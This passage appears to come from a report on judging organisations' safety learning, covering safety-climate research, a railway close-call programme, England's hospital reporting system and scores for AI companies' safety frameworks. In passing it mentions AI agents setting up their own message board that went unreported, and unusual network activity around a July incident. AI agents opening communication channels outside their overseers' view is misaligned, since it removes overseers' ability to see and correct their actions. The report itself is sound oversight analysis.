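Even an organisation that does well on these measures may not have fewer accidents. The largest body of research on this question uses surveys to measure safety climate, the priority that staff think their organisation gives to safety. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found that a better climate went with fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was about −0.39 when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work group, and about −0.14 for individuals' own views. These correlations suggest that group climate accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents, and individual views for about 2 per cent.

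A correlation between safety climate and accidents doesn't show which came first. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found that the link was consistent across settings only in studies that measured climate before the accidents. This gives some support to the idea that climate affects accidents, since later accidents can't change earlier survey answers. But in 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who see a colleague get hurt probably think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Another factor, such as good staffing, could also improve climate and reduce accidents.

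Studies that survey people only once are weaker evidence. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of Ethiopian building workers, notes that it can't show whether a poor climate led to injuries or injuries lowered people's opinion of the climate. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* found that climate affected accident risk only indirectly, through stress. It also cites research linking a poor climate to under-reporting of accidents. If workplaces with the worst climates under-report accidents, the link between climate and accidents could be stronger than the correlations suggest.

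Experiments could settle much of this, but there are few. A 2022 systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no eligible study that tested whether changing safety culture reduces accidents. It found 11 that tried to improve safety climate or norms, only two of them randomised. A poor survey result is a good reason for managers to look more closely at a team, but there is little proof that raising the score will prevent accidents.

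### The railway close-call programme

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), the railway counterpart of aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), provides better evidence about cause. An outside body, usually NASA, removes the names from each report, and then a team of union members, managers and federal inspectors looks for causes and recommends fixes. The system protects workers from discipline when they report certain events.

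*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four sites for five years each. The sites were not randomly assigned, so the evaluators compared each site before and after it joined C3RS, and with similar sites where they could find them.

| Site | Change in derailments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down 41% (human error only) | No significant change at a similar site on the same railway |
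| 2 | Down 30% in months when workers used the programme heavily | No comparison site; allowing for heavier snow in the programme's years, the drop would be close to 50% |
| 3 | Down 20%, which could be chance | None |
| 4 | Down 41% (human error only), which could be chance | Down 39% at the comparison site |

Derailment rates fell by the same percentage at Sites 1 and 4, but the comparison sites suggest that the programme helped only at Site 1. Site 1's rate fell from 4.85 to 2.87 derailments per 100,000 cars moved, while its comparison site's rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.35. If Site 1 had followed the same trend as its comparison site, its final rate would have been nearly twice as high. Site 4's final rate was only about 4 per cent below what its comparison site's trend would have predicted, so the programme probably made no difference there, although without that comparison its managers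 could have claimed a great success.

The results from Site 1 are the strongest evidence that the programme itself prevented accidents, but they aren't conclusive. The site's derailment rate had been more than twice that of the comparison site, so it had more room to improve, and it ran another safety programme for part of the same period.

Site 2's statistics are weaker, but a convincing explanation supports them. When a train runs through a switch set the wrong way, it damages the switch. Crews used to try to fix the damage without telling anyone, and if they did it badly, the next train could derail. Once they were protected from discipline, they told managers, who had the switch repaired straight away. Injuries at Site 2 were also 18 per cent lower when the programme was most active.

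The evaluators also count a 39 per cent fall in disciplinary hearings at Site 3 as a benefit. The fall probably saved money, but it isn't evidence of safer work, because a programme that protects people from discipline should reduce hearings even if their behaviour doesn't change.

Site 4 had the highest reporting rate of the four sites, but it ran the programme least well, and some of its workers seemed to care more about the protection than about describing what had happened. The Federal Railroad Administration reported that, at the programme's midpoint, the sites averaged between 0.60 and 2.96 reports per 100 eligible workers a month. Someone who ranked the sites by those figures could have chosen the wrong one to copy. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the detail in reports matters more than their number.

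Later evidence is less encouraging. Multer and colleagues found that railways in the programme sometimes had lower accident rates than other railways, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not account for other differences between them. Both freight railways in the original trial withdrew. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* describes a new pilot at one of the largest railways, but examines how the railway ran it rather than whether accidents fell. The programme can probably prevent accidents where managers and unions act on the reports, but we don't know how often they do.

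### Millions of reports in England

England's health service received safety reports much faster than people could investigate them. Its National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 and became one of the world's largest collections of such reports. In 2015, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analysed nearly 5.9 million reports that acute hospitals had sent to the system over a decade. About 70 per cent described events that did no harm, and 0.9 per cent described severe harm or death.

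Howell and colleagues found no significant relationship between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or patient satisfaction. They advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, which regulators had been doing. Staff reported somewhat more where they thought reports were confidential and where they heard what came of them, but these correlations were weak.

The system also missed most of what went wrong. In 2007, Ali Sari and colleagues compared one hospital's reports with the case notes of 1,006 admissions. They found 324 safety incidents in all, of which staff had reported 54 (17 per cent). Staff had reported about 5 per cent of the incidents that harmed a patient. The study covered only one hospital, but it shows that a very large database can still give a poor picture of serious harm.

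In his 2016 article *The problem with incident reporting*, Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in airlines and hospitals, explained much of the disappointment. He argued that health care had copied aviation's reporting forms and databases but gave too little attention to the work that follows a report. Airline safety staff treat a report as a reason to investigate, and they concentrate on events that are new, surprising or serious. Hospitals asked staff to report almost everything and then treated the totals as a measure of performance.

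Reporting may still have reduced harm in English hospitals, since nobody knows how many patients they would have harmed without it. But the evidence suggests that AI companies and regulators should decide how many reports they can investigate properly before they ask for more. AI companies could repeat England's mistake very quickly, because an automated monitor can produce more alerts in a week than a hospital's staff can write reports in years.

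### Scoring AI companies from their documents

Outsiders have few such figures for AI companies, so they mostly score what the companies publish. Stelling and colleagues rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from older industries. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. The median for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 per cent. The median for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion.

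Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on plans to find previously unknown risks, which may be the most worrying result for a company that wants to learn. These frameworks concentrate on dangers the companies have already named, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company could follow one exactly and still have no plan for unexpected behaviour, such as agents setting up their own message board.

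Stelling and colleagues estimate that a company could score 54 per cent just by adopting, on each point, the best practice that any of the 12 companies had already written down. The difficulty of the science therefore can't be the only reason for low scores. Some companies also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why, and many use phrases such as "may consider" that make it hard to tell later whether they kept a promise.

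The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also looked at reporting channels in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. It gave no company an overall grade above C+ and noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

A written policy can be very different from what people do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Despite OpenAI's published policy, news of the agents' message board did not reach the people handling the July outage. Staff probably saw the board as a technical oddity, which people don't normally report through a whistleblowing channel. Anthropic, which had the highest framework score, took 72 days to notice the false tip. That isn't entirely a fair test, since the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and Anthropic published the incident itself.

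A better rating would be based on how people use the channels. In California, the updates and briefings that SB 53 requires should already leave records of this. An auditor could check how many people reported something, how long each waited for an answer and what changed. If nobody has used a channel for a year, a short anonymous survey could show whether staff have no concerns, don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

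### What to look for on a visit

An inspector or board member should begin with the original list of reports, because a summary will mostly contain the cases that went well. She can pick ten at random from about a year ago and follow each to the place where something should have changed. If, according to the record, engineers blocked a connection, she can ask someone to try connecting. She should also talk to the people who wrote the reports, without their managers present, and ask whether anyone told them what happened as a result.

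She can then ask who looks at the evidence. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its July incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before the company began its search, whether network logs existed, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, the company had not answered when first asked about activity before the search. These are good questions for any AI company. A good answer includes the reviewer's name and the date of the last review.

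A team that reports nothing deserves an early visit from an inspector because, as Edmondson's hospital study suggests, its members may be hiding their mistakes. The inspector can check a sample of the team's logs for unreported events and, if she finds any, ask the staff why they didn't report them.

Anyone assessing an organisation should also find out whether following up reports is somebody's main job. Metro-North, a commuter railway near New York, gave its close-call programme a full-time manager and placed the post in the operations department, close to the people who could make changes. The manager supplies the review team with data, trains its members and settles questions between them and management. On most of the other railways, the reviewers were ordinary workers with little time for the task and limited power to get anything expensive approved.

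Some results should make a board suspicious. If every measure improves every quarter, somebody may be choosing measures that make the organisation look good. If nearly all the corrective actions are reminders or extra training, the hazards are probably still there. If only junior staff appear in the reports, senior people's decisions may not be getting reviewed.

The most convincing sign of learning is an expensive or disruptive change made after an event in which nobody was hurt. The board can ask managers when they last delayed a launch, stopped a test or spent a lot of money because of a near miss, and then ask the person who reported it whether their account is true.
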